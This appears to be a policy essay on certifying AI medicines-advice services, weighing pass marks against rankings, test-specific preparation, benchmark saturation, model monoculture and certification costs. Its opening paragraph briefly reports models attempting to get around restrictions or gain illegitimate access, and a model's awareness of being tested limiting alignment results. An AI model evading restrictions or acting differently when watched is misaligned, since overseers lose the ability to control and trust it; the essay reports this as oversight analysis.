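Rare problems call for large-scale monitoring. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a test of 1,000 similar outputs would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Developers seem to accept that tests are not enough. OpenAI says that the model's awareness of tests limits what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra show, and that it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The industry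 developers interviewed by Li and colleagues based their safety decisions on deliberate attacks by testers, usage records and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks.

Incident reports also have a weakness, because patients often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues could barely tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones, so they would probably have reported few of the errors. The medicines examiner should therefore collect reports of serious harm but also have independent pharmacists mark a random sample of real conversations, with the patients' consent. In a monthly sample of 500, a fall in the true rate of acceptable answers from 93% to 85% would raise the expected number of unacceptable ones from 35 to 75. That increase is far larger than chance would explain, so the examiner could suspend the certificate before it expires.

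## How pass marks and rankings change what developers work on

Once an examiner announces a medicines examination, developers have a reason to do whatever raises their scores, including work that doesn't help patients. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less informative when people make it a target. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) apply the law to AI benchmarks in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They describe developers raising scores by using what they know about how a test works or, more seriously, by training a model on the test questions.

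A result from the economics of pay helps show how much of developers' work a test will redirect, and whether a pass mark redirects as much as a ranking. Goodhart's law is too general to show either.

### What a reward for measured work displaces

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants someone to do two tasks but can measure only one. Its example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' scores in basic skills. Creative thinking and good writing also matter, but the tests don't cover them. Because teachers have limited time and attention, a bonus for test scores gives them a reason to neglect the rest.

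Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. The best reward for each unit of effort on task 1 is then

a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how fast effort on task 2 becomes more costly for the worker as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra effort on task 1 adds to that cost. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is therefore the amount of task 2 that the worker drops for each extra unit of task 1. If both tasks are worth 10 per unit and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best reward is 5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is zero. (When the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the full formula gives a smaller reward.)

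Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part, such as building work that needs care as well as speed. For these jobs, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured part, even if that part can be measured accurately. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most developers, since they also want satisfied customers.

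In this theory, rewards rise with every unit of measured performance. Rankings are similar, because any extra point can move a developer up a place. With a certificate, a developer gains nothing from scoring above the pass mark, so certification should leave more room for work that the test doesn't measure.

### A developer with ten units of effort

Suppose Developer A has 10 units of effort to spend on its medicines service before the examination. A unit of general work, such as correcting what the model has learned about drug interactions, improves the service and adds 1 point to its score. A unit of test-specific preparation, such as practising the examiner's usual question formats, adds 2 points but doesn't help patients. The score is 2p + g, where p is the units of preparation and g is the units of general work.

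If Developer A spent all 10 units on general work, it would score 10 and fail a test with a pass mark of 14. Each unit it moves from general work to preparation raises its score by 1 point, so it has to move 4 to pass. A developer that cares about general quality stops there, with 4 units on preparation and 6 on general work. In a contest for the top score, each further unit it moves also adds a point, so Developer A spends all 10 on preparation and scores 20, although its service has not improved.

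Now suppose the examiner writes new, secret questions for each sitting, so that a unit of preparation yields only 0.5 points. A developer with 10 units can no longer reach 14 points, so the examiner resets the pass mark to 8. A developer who spends all 10 units on general work then passes by 2 points.

| Test | Preparation | General work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known style of question, pass mark of 14 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
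| Known style of question, ranking | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Fresh questions, pass mark of 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fresh questions, ranking | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A ranking does no harm in the last row, because general work earns more points than preparation. Rankings push effort towards whatever raises the score fastest, and how bad that is depends on the questions. (If preparation pays better for some kinds of system than for others, a test may also affect which kind developers choose to build.)

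The new pass mark of 8 is stricter than the old one of 14, although it is lower. A developer that used all 10 units could pass the old test with no general work, and would fail if it did more than 6 units of it. To pass the new test, the same developer needs at least 6 units of general work. The change matters even more for a developer that doesn't care about quality and wants the certificate for as little work as possible. It could pass the old test with 7 units of preparation, whereas the least work that passes the new test is 8 units, all of them general.

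Developers with different resources respond differently to the same pass mark. On the old test, a company with 14 units of resources passes on general work alone and can ignore the examination. A company with 7 units has to spend all of them on preparation. A company with 6 can't pass even if it does the same, so it has no reason to prepare. The pass mark changes what developers work on only if they would otherwise fail but could pass by preparing, and those that can barely pass have to give up the most general work.

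Because test results depend partly on chance, the pass mark influences developers most when their services are close to it. With a pass mark of 900 out of 1,000, raising a service's true rate from 89% to 90% roughly triples its chance of passing, while a one-point gain from 80% or 92% makes almost no difference. Developers also need a margin against bad luck, so a cautious developer in the model might aim for 16 and spend 6 units on preparation.

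Once every developer passes comfortably, a pass mark discourages them from letting quality fall but gives them no reason to improve further. A ranking continues to give them a reason, because there is always a place to gain or defend.

The model overstates the difference between a ranking and a pass mark because it assumes the tenth unit of preparation is as productive as the first. Real developers probably learn a test's format quickly and then gain less from further preparation. If preparation stopped helping after 5 units, a developer in the ranking contest would split its effort equally, putting only slightly more into preparation than the 4 units it would under the pass mark.

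### Car makers and the untested side

Ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that crash-tests cars, provide a fairly direct way to check the model. The top rating, "good", works like a pass mark, because a car that exceeds the threshold gets no higher rating. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, always on the driver's side, hit a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

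IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating in these tests. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the Toyota RAV4, whose structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's side.

Some of these differences had causes other than one-sided strengthening. Three of the seven cars had similar structures on both sides, and one of those lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Engineers could see the difference between the sides of the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue after removing the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also protected the passenger's side less well. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's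 side alone.

A second experiment makes it more likely that the test caused this. IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other SUV, and both would have earned a good rating. Many cars are built for sale around the world, and testers in countries where the driver sits on the right hit that side. The RAV4 therefore protected both sides in the type of crash tested on both sides, but only one side in the type that only IIHS tested.

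The manufacturers had some excuse for improving the driver's side first. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if this let them improve more vehicles quickly, and many cars carry only a driver. Even so, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

IIHS chooses at random which side of the roof to load in its roof-strength test, as Mays reported for Cars.com. Because manufacturers don't know which side it will choose, they have to reinforce both. Fresh questions have the same effect in the effort model. For small overlap crashes, IIHS instead added a separate passenger-side rating. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that ten models earned a good rating the first time, whereas most had done badly when the driver-side test was new.

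### Schools and pupils near the cut

Evidence from American schools suggests that a pass mark affects which pupils get attention. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools faced consequences that depended on how many pupils reached a set level of proficiency. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the Act's introduction in Chicago in 2002 and a similar local reform in 1996. Both reforms produced noticeable gains in reading and mathematics among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The required level varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the level that applied at the time.

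Slides by Neal and Schanzenbach include a press report in which a teacher recalled being told "to cross off the kids who would never pass", and then the ones who would pass if they took the test the next day. The school wanted teachers to concentrate on the remaining students.

An AI company with ten services that wanted as many certificates as possible would do best to work on the services just below the pass mark, even if users of its worst service were in more danger. A company with only one service can't neglect one to improve another, but the examiner should expect the same pattern across companies, with most of the response to the test coming from those near the pass mark.

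Supporters of school testing wanted to bring business practices into education. At the same time, according to VoxEU, economists were trying to explain why private firms so rarely tie pay to objective measures of performance.

### Training for the test task

AI developers also put substantial resources into raising test scores. In their review of about 110 studies, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The amount spent doesn't show whether the work improved the system more generally or only prepared it for the test.

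In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which are models not yet turned into chat assistants, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones, which made it look as if developers had found much better ways to train.

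The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap between old and new models was about half a point on each test, which could easily be chance. The older models had gained most from the practice, probably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

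In another experiment, the researchers changed the format of MMLU, which normally gives a model four possible answers to choose from. When they instead measured which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' lead shrank from 7 points to less than 1. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the options were hidden but led by 11 or 12 points once the researchers listed them. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but their knowledge had not noticeably improved.

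Preparation of this kind can decide who passes. If the medicines examination used multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 70%, a model at 65% might pass after learning the format, without learning anything new about medicines. Preparation can also change rankings. The Qwen 1.5 family of models started well ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, but after equal practice none of the three was clearly better relative to the computing it had used.

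The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well become better at school mathematics, which would help a parent who wants homework help. Training on the test task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it, is therefore broader than test-specific preparation, since some of it may raise competence as much as the score. The models they tested are also old by now, though they found similar effects in 36 chat models and on five further benchmarks.

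Certification might redirect more work than these benchmarks did, because developers can choose among benchmarks. Baack and colleagues recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 companies and research groups highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. A company that scores poorly on one benchmark can therefore advertise its score on another, but it can't substitute another test for a compulsory one.

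### When the scores bunch together

After years of such work, the best systems may all have nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They took the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and calculated

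S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, for 29 of the 60.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the standard error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from distorting the comparison, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so a 1,000-question test counts as having about 32. If the best model scored 95% on that test and the fifth-best scored 93%, S would be 0.89, but it would be only 0.03 if all 1,000 questions were counted. When the researchers redid their analysis with the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five. S also doesn't depend on how high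 the scores are, so a benchmark on which the top five models all do equally badly counts as saturated too.

The link between age and saturation is fairly weak. About 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. In a joint analysis, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors, though the formula for S already includes the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that secret questions helped, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, which is too few to show whether they do. Secret questions can also stay the same for years, unlike the fresh questions in the effort model. The researchers recommend regular updates and rotating hidden questions.

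Saturation is a much bigger problem for a ranking than for a pass mark. When the top five systems differ only by chance, buyers learn nothing from their order, but developers still gain publicity from coming first. They therefore have a reason to chase meaningless points, for instance by entering many variants. If every medicines service passes a valid examination, patients get what the examiner intended. Akhtar and colleagues also accept that saturation can reflect real mastery of a task. Once every service passes, the pass mark no longer gives developers a reason to improve, but raising it makes sense only if patients need a higher minimum.

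Before 2012, nearly every car had a good rating in the moderate overlap test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS studied frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings and found that about a quarter were small overlap collisions. It then designed a new test for these collisions, and at first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating.

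### When preparation is improvement

Preparing for a well-designed test is arguably just a way to improve. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) supports this view with its finding that drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjustment for vehicle type, vehicle weight and who was driving. Cars with good ratings may also have been safer in other ways, but the figure covers all frontal crashes, and IIHS expects a larger benefit in the kind the test imitates. Manufacturers strengthened these cars to do well in a test, and the stronger structure also protects drivers on the road. By 2023, nearly every car IIHS tested had a good rating on both sides.

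Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training AI models for a test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. The researchers doubt that anyone could detect or prevent test-specific training in AI, so they would rather give every model the same practice before comparing them. This is a fair way to compare models for research, but it suits certification less well, because the examiner would be certifying a specially trained version that patients never use.

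In the effort model, whether the optimists are right depends on how much preparation improves real quality. Suppose each unit of preparation also adds v units of real quality, and each unit of general work adds 1. With a pass mark of 14, Developer A does 4 units of preparation and 6 of general work, for a quality of 6 + 4v. Competing for the top score gives 10v. If v is 0.5, quality is 8 under the pass mark and 5 under the ranking, compared with 10 if there were no test and Developer A did only general work. If v is 1, quality is 10 in all three cases, so the test doesn't reduce it. If v is above 1, preparation is more useful than general work, and a ranking would improve the service more than a pass mark would.

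Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for another favourable case, in which work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, as when a pupil who reads fluently can think harder about the text. C₁₂ is then negative, and the best reward is higher than if the tasks were unconnected. A developer that builds a reliable list of drug interactions for the examination might find it easier to write useful warnings that the examiner never marks.

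An examiner can't observe v directly but can look for signs of it by changing one feature of the test that shouldn't matter. IIHS crashed the other side of the car, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues hid the answer options. In the medicines examination, the examiner could reword some of last year's questions as a worried parent would ask them and measure how far each service's score falls. A model that had practised the official phrasing would lose many of its points, while one that had learned to ask for a child's weight before giving a dose would keep most of them, even if its developer taught it this only because the examination required it.

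## Whether shared tests make developers adopt the same approach

In the effort model, a developer could choose only how to divide its work between preparation and general improvement. A real developer can also change what it builds. If systems like Developer A's earn more points for the same work, other companies may imitate them, and after a few years every certified medicines service might use a large language model even though no rule required one. People who make this argument against certification tests need five premises:

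1. Passing matters enough for developers to change their plans.
2. The test favours some approaches by more than their real merit.
3. Switching to a favoured approach costs a developer less than failing.
4. The test causes more convergence than shared data, shared hardware and economies of scale would cause anyway.
5. The variety that disappears was worth keeping.

Most of the evidence comes from AI research, where people compete for the top of a ranking, so it only partly applies to tests with a pass mark.

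### How much a test matters to developers

A test changes developers' plans only if failing it has consequences. Failing the EU's coming assessments of biometric systems will have consequences, whereas a company that thinks its AILuminate grade is unfair can ignore it.

In academic research, the pressure comes from reviewers. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe reviewers who criticise a paper for leaving out a particular benchmark or not reaching the best score on it. They also checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to language models. All of them used GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks.

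*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far researchers had settled on the same datasets. It analysed 26,691 papers in 133 areas of machine learning, such as recognising faces or judging the mood of a text. For each area it calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median in 2020 was 0.60, which is the coefficient an area with four datasets would have if one had 70% of the use and the others had 10% each.

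After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where its direction depended on the statistical model. One of the researchers told AIhub that about 12 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use.

These figures describe the tests, not the methods. Researchers who share a dataset can use quite different techniques on it, so concentration on a few datasets could lead methods to converge but does not show that they have.

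Companies agree less about which tests matter. Baack and colleagues found that the most popular benchmark of 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the model releases they analysed. The fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16%, and 27 of the 139 releases highlighted no benchmark. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones. Developers probably run many more tests than they advertise, so the counts don't show everything they train for. Still, none of these benchmarks influenced the industry as much as a compulsory examination would.

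### When the question format favours one approach

Suppose the medicines examiner uses multiple-choice questions. Developer B's software is poor at matching what it finds in the database to one of four written answers, which patients never need it to do. A unit of general work improves the safety of both developers' services equally, but it adds 1 point to A's score and only 0.6 to B's. The other assumptions are unchanged. Each developer has 10 units of effort, and a unit of preparation adds 2 points on the test with a known style of question but only 0.5 on the test with new, secret questions.

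If B spends p units preparing for the known style of question, its score is

2p + 0.6 × (10 − p) = 6 + 1.4p

so it needs about 5.7 units of preparation to reach the pass mark of 14, compared with A's 4. With fresh questions B does best by spending everything on general work, but it scores only 6 against a pass mark of 8 and fails.

| Test | Developer | Preparation | General work | Score | Result |
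|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known style of question, pass mark of 14 | A | 4 | 6 | 14 | Pass |
| Known style of question, pass mark of 14 | B | 5.7 | 4.3 | 14 | Pass |
| Fresh questions, pass mark of 8 | A | 0 | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| Fresh questions, pass mark of 8 | B | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fail |

Fresh questions curb preparation, but they don't make a test neutral between approaches. In this case they hurt B, because on the old test it could make up for the awkward format by practising. No single pass mark can correct a biased format. Lowering the pass mark to 6 would let B through, but it would also admit a developer that used A's approach and had done only 6 units of general work, even though that developer's service had improved less than B's.

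The premise holds only if the format doesn't matter to patients. If B lost points because its software misunderstood vague questions, and patients also ask vague questions, the lower score would reflect a real weakness. A minimum is meant to protect patients from such weaknesses, even if that removes an approach from the market.

Rankings in AI research depend heavily on which tasks the organisers choose. Dehghani and colleagues took about 55 models' scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and recalculated the averages for all 70 combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one combination. Many of the models were variants of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, so a change of winner didn't necessarily mean that a different approach had won.

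Their analysis of GLUE is more directly relevant to the premise. Seven of its eight tasks ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text, and transformers have a built-in mechanism for doing that. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different kinds of network. This is plausible, but it is a guess.

A small bias matters less with a pass mark than in a ranking. If the format lowers the score of B's approach from 96% to 93%, B loses first place in a ranking but still passes an examination with a pass mark of 90%. Specialised systems are at greater risk. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging over many tasks favours all-round systems. A service that dealt only with children's doses, for example, could be the safest on that subject and still fail a general examination on medicines.

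The choice of marker can also favour one approach. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one language model's answers as the key for marking others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the marker's counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong when the marker's answer was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

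Suppose Developers A and B each get 900 of the 1,000 questions right. The model that marks them has no answer key, so it compares their answers with its own, which are also right on 900 questions. It gives the same wrong answer as A on 60 questions and as B on 10, and otherwise its errors fall on different questions from theirs. A would score 920 and B 820. With a pass mark of 900, A would pass and B would fail, although they were equally accurate. An answer key written by pharmacists would give both 900.

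### What it costs to switch

Suppose switching to A's approach would take k of B's 10 units of effort. B would then need 8 units of general work to pass the test with fresh questions, so it could pass if k were no more than 2. B can already pass the test with a known style of question without switching. If it switched, preparation for that test would take another 4 + k units, leaving 6 − 2k for general work, which is more than its present 4.3 only if k is below about 0.86.

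When the format is biased, the test with fresh questions therefore pushes developers harder to converge, although it does more to prevent test-specific preparation. If switching costs more than 2 units, B can't pass that test with either approach. B would then have to sell its service without a certificate or leave the market. The certified services would become more alike even though no developer had switched.

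A real company might need to switch only in part. B could adapt a ready-made language model to handle the multiple-choice format and keep taking every dose from its database. This might be cheap, and it would preserve most of what makes B's errors different from A's. The two services would become more alike only in the component that the test exercises.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who want to leave the dominant approach face a different problem, because they must introduce a new idea while competing with methods that others have tuned for years. Their example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks delayed neural translation, though they accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed it was better. They also say that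 it had to wait for enough data, computing power and better training methods, which could explain much of the delay by themselves.

A fixed pass mark disadvantages newcomers less than a ranking does. If established services score 97% and a new kind of service scores 92%, the newcomer comes last in a ranking, but with a pass mark of 90% it gets the same certificate as the others and can earn money while it improves. A pass mark that rises as other systems improve, as AILuminate's can, protects newcomers less.

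### Tests, chips and money in the history of AI

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that shared benchmark tests narrowed AI research, preparing the field for a "monoculture" in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger neural networks. Their historical study draws on archives, interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and estimates of how much researchers published on different techniques from 1993 to 2018.

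In the mid-1980s the American military research agency DARPA organised a speech recognition competition to measure what it was getting for its money. Teams had to transcribe recordings they had not seen before, and the most accurate would win the funding. The test let in an unfashionable method, the hidden Markov model, a statistical method from the 1960s that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". In 1987 it narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and it won clearly the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

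Over the next 25 years benchmarks spread to other areas of AI, but researchers did not settle on one approach. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times. Koch and Peterson say this was because reviewers and theorists valued qualities besides accuracy, such as simplicity and needing little data, and because the approaches were about equally accurate with the computers and datasets of the time.

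In a 2012 competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the organisers fixed the images and the scoring but let entrants use any method. A neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry by more than 10 percentage points. It had nearly the same structure as a network from 1989, but its developers trained it on graphics cards, which let them increase the number of parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this freedom to choose a method as typical of machine learning, where "anything goes" as long as the method does well on the benchmark.

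Neural networks also displaced older techniques in face recognition during the 2010s. The American standards agency NIST has long run open face recognition evaluations, in which developers submit finished software and NIST measures its errors, whatever method the software uses. An outcome test can evidently let a new approach overtake an established one, as long as the new approach is clearly better at what the test measures.

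After 2012, researchers converged on the winning method, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013. Research on other techniques stayed at roughly the same level, according to Koch and Peterson, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. They attribute part of this to benchmarks. If researchers can publish only by beating the best score, their safest choice is to improve the leading method slightly.

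Koch and Peterson also describe causes that have little to do with tests. Graphics cards and very large datasets helped neural networks much more than they helped other methods. Google and Facebook had the data and the computers, and they hired leading researchers. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. That reasoning would appeal to a company even without benchmarks, as long as its customers noticed the improvement.

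The timing suggests that benchmarks alone were not enough to narrow the field. Researchers used them for 25 years while approaches stayed varied, and the field narrowed only after the chips and data became available. Benchmarks may still have sped up the change by showing everyone at once how large deep learning's advantage was. The later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as influencing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which deep learning excelled, while deep learning systems were so opaque that researchers found it harder to judge them in other ways. Nobody can say how large each effect was, because there is no history of AI without benchmarks for comparison.

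The history is also about rankings, and the mechanism Koch and Peterson describe depends on developers having to beat the best score. With a fixed pass mark, a service that uses an older method keeps its certificate as long as it clears the mark. Customers may still leave it for a better one, but that ordinary competition would happen without a test. A compulsory pass mark is harsher than a ranking only towards approaches that fall below it, because it keeps them off the market and a poor ranking doesn't.

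Clauses about how to build a system, such as the Chinese standard's rules on training data, could cause convergence more directly than questions do.

### How alike today's language models are

If developers had converged, their systems should make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked for this on two public leaderboards, one with 71 language models and the other with 349. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, which had more options per question, the average was 42%, where random choice would give 13%.

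Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors than other models did. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In one odd case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

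Part of this pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key. The first leaderboard uses MMLU, a general knowledge test that critics have faulted for its wrong answers, as Baack and colleagues note. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same error, and this will happen more often with better models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who independently give an event a 10% chance will make the same error if it happens.

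Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how hard it is to decide what counts as too much agreement. The usual starting point is the agreement that two independent systems would reach by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

For two models that are each 80% accurate, this gives an expected agreement of 68%. But suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance on the other half. Both are still 80% accurate overall, and their errors on any given question are still independent, but the differences in difficulty alone raise their agreement to 76%.

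Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards with a statistical method that allows for such differences. Most of the apparent similarity shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The models may never have been unusually alike, but the method could also have missed real similarity, because it estimates how hard the questions are from the models' own errors. If all the models get a question wrong because they share a misconception, the method treats the question as hard and doesn't count the shared error as a sign of unusual similarity.

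A second experiment supports that explanation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors didn't seem correlated. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because some of these got different questions right. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when every system in the comparison is alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement, so an analyst always has to choose how flexible to make it.

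None of these studies shows what caused the similarity. Models trained on much the same web text would share errors even without a benchmark. The medicines examiner could learn more by giving all the services the same questions before announcing the examination and again three years later, and by doing the same in a country without such an examination. If errors became more alike in both countries, the examination would probably not be the main cause. The examiner would also have to test some very different respondents, such as human pharmacists, to recognise a misconception that all the services share.

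### What variety is worth

Losing an approach can mean losing ideas that would have become useful later. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better than neural networks on benchmarks, and Lotfi and colleagues recall that most researchers turned their attention to them. A small group kept working on neural networks, which made AlexNet possible in 2012. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a field needs places where unpromising ideas can survive. Such examples come from ideas that succeeded, however, and a fair estimate of the value of variety would also count the money spent on ideas that never did. A certification test may also have little effect on research, because a company can keep studying an approach that it isn't yet allowed to sell.

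Variety benefits users mainly by protecting them against correlated failure. Suppose five medicines services each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous drug interaction. If their errors are independent, all five miss it in one of every 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If the services are identical, all five miss it in one of every ten.

A small shared weakness removes most of this protection. Suppose each of the five services still misses 10% of interactions, but all five miss the same 1% because they rely on the same faulty reference book. If their other errors are independent, all five miss about one interaction in 100, which is a thousand times as often as if all their errors were independent. Developers with very different software can therefore provide much less protection than their designs suggest.

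Evidence from language models is consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would achieve 98.7%, so that figure means little by itself.

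Correlated failure can also lead different organisations to turn away the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would agree about them, so the gap overstates the harm. The difficulty of measuring "excess" similarity makes it harder to attribute correlated failure to a test, but a wrongly rejected applicant is harmed just as much whether the models agreed because they had similar training or because the case was hard.

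How much patients gain from variety depends on how they use the services. If a patient consults only one of the five, there is a 10% chance that it will miss the interaction, whether or not the services are identical. If the services are independent, at least one will miss it in 41% of cases, compared with 10% if they are identical, so there will be more cases in which some patients get bad advice. But another service will nearly always get it right, and a pharmacist who notices the disagreement can trace the error. When identical services miss the interaction, every patient who asks gets the same bad advice, and there is no disagreement for a pharmacist to notice.

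Variety may also not be worth having if the alternatives are worse. Suppose the best approach misses only 2% of interactions, while five different, independent services each miss 10%. Patients who consult one service would be safer if every developer adopted the best approach. A hospital that consulted all five, and investigated whenever any of them raised an alarm, would be much safer with the varied services. All five would miss the same interaction only once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in 50 if they all used the best approach. The hospital would also have more false alarms, however. If each independent service raised one in 5% of harmless cases, the hospital would have to investigate about 23% of those cases.

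## How the cost of certification affects the number of developers

Even a test that favours no approach can reduce the number of developers, because each developer has to pay for it and the price depends little on the company's size. An examiner needs about 1,000 questions to distinguish a service that answers 88% of questions acceptably from one that answers 92%, whether the service has a hundred users or ten million.

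### The cost of one examination and of many

Suppose Developer A has a million subscribers who each pay $60 a year, and a newcomer with a similar language model has 10,000. Preparing for certification the first time costs either company $200,000, mostly for documents and for software that connects the service to the examiner's. A full examination costs $40,000, and the shorter test that follows a change to the model's instructions or filters costs $8,000. Both companies retrain their models every quarter and make ten smaller changes a year. (All these figures are invented.)

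| | Developer A | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60 million | $600,000 |
| Certification in the first year | $440,000 (0.7% of revenue) | $440,000 (73%) |
| Certification in each later year | $240,000 (0.4%) | $240,000 (40%) |
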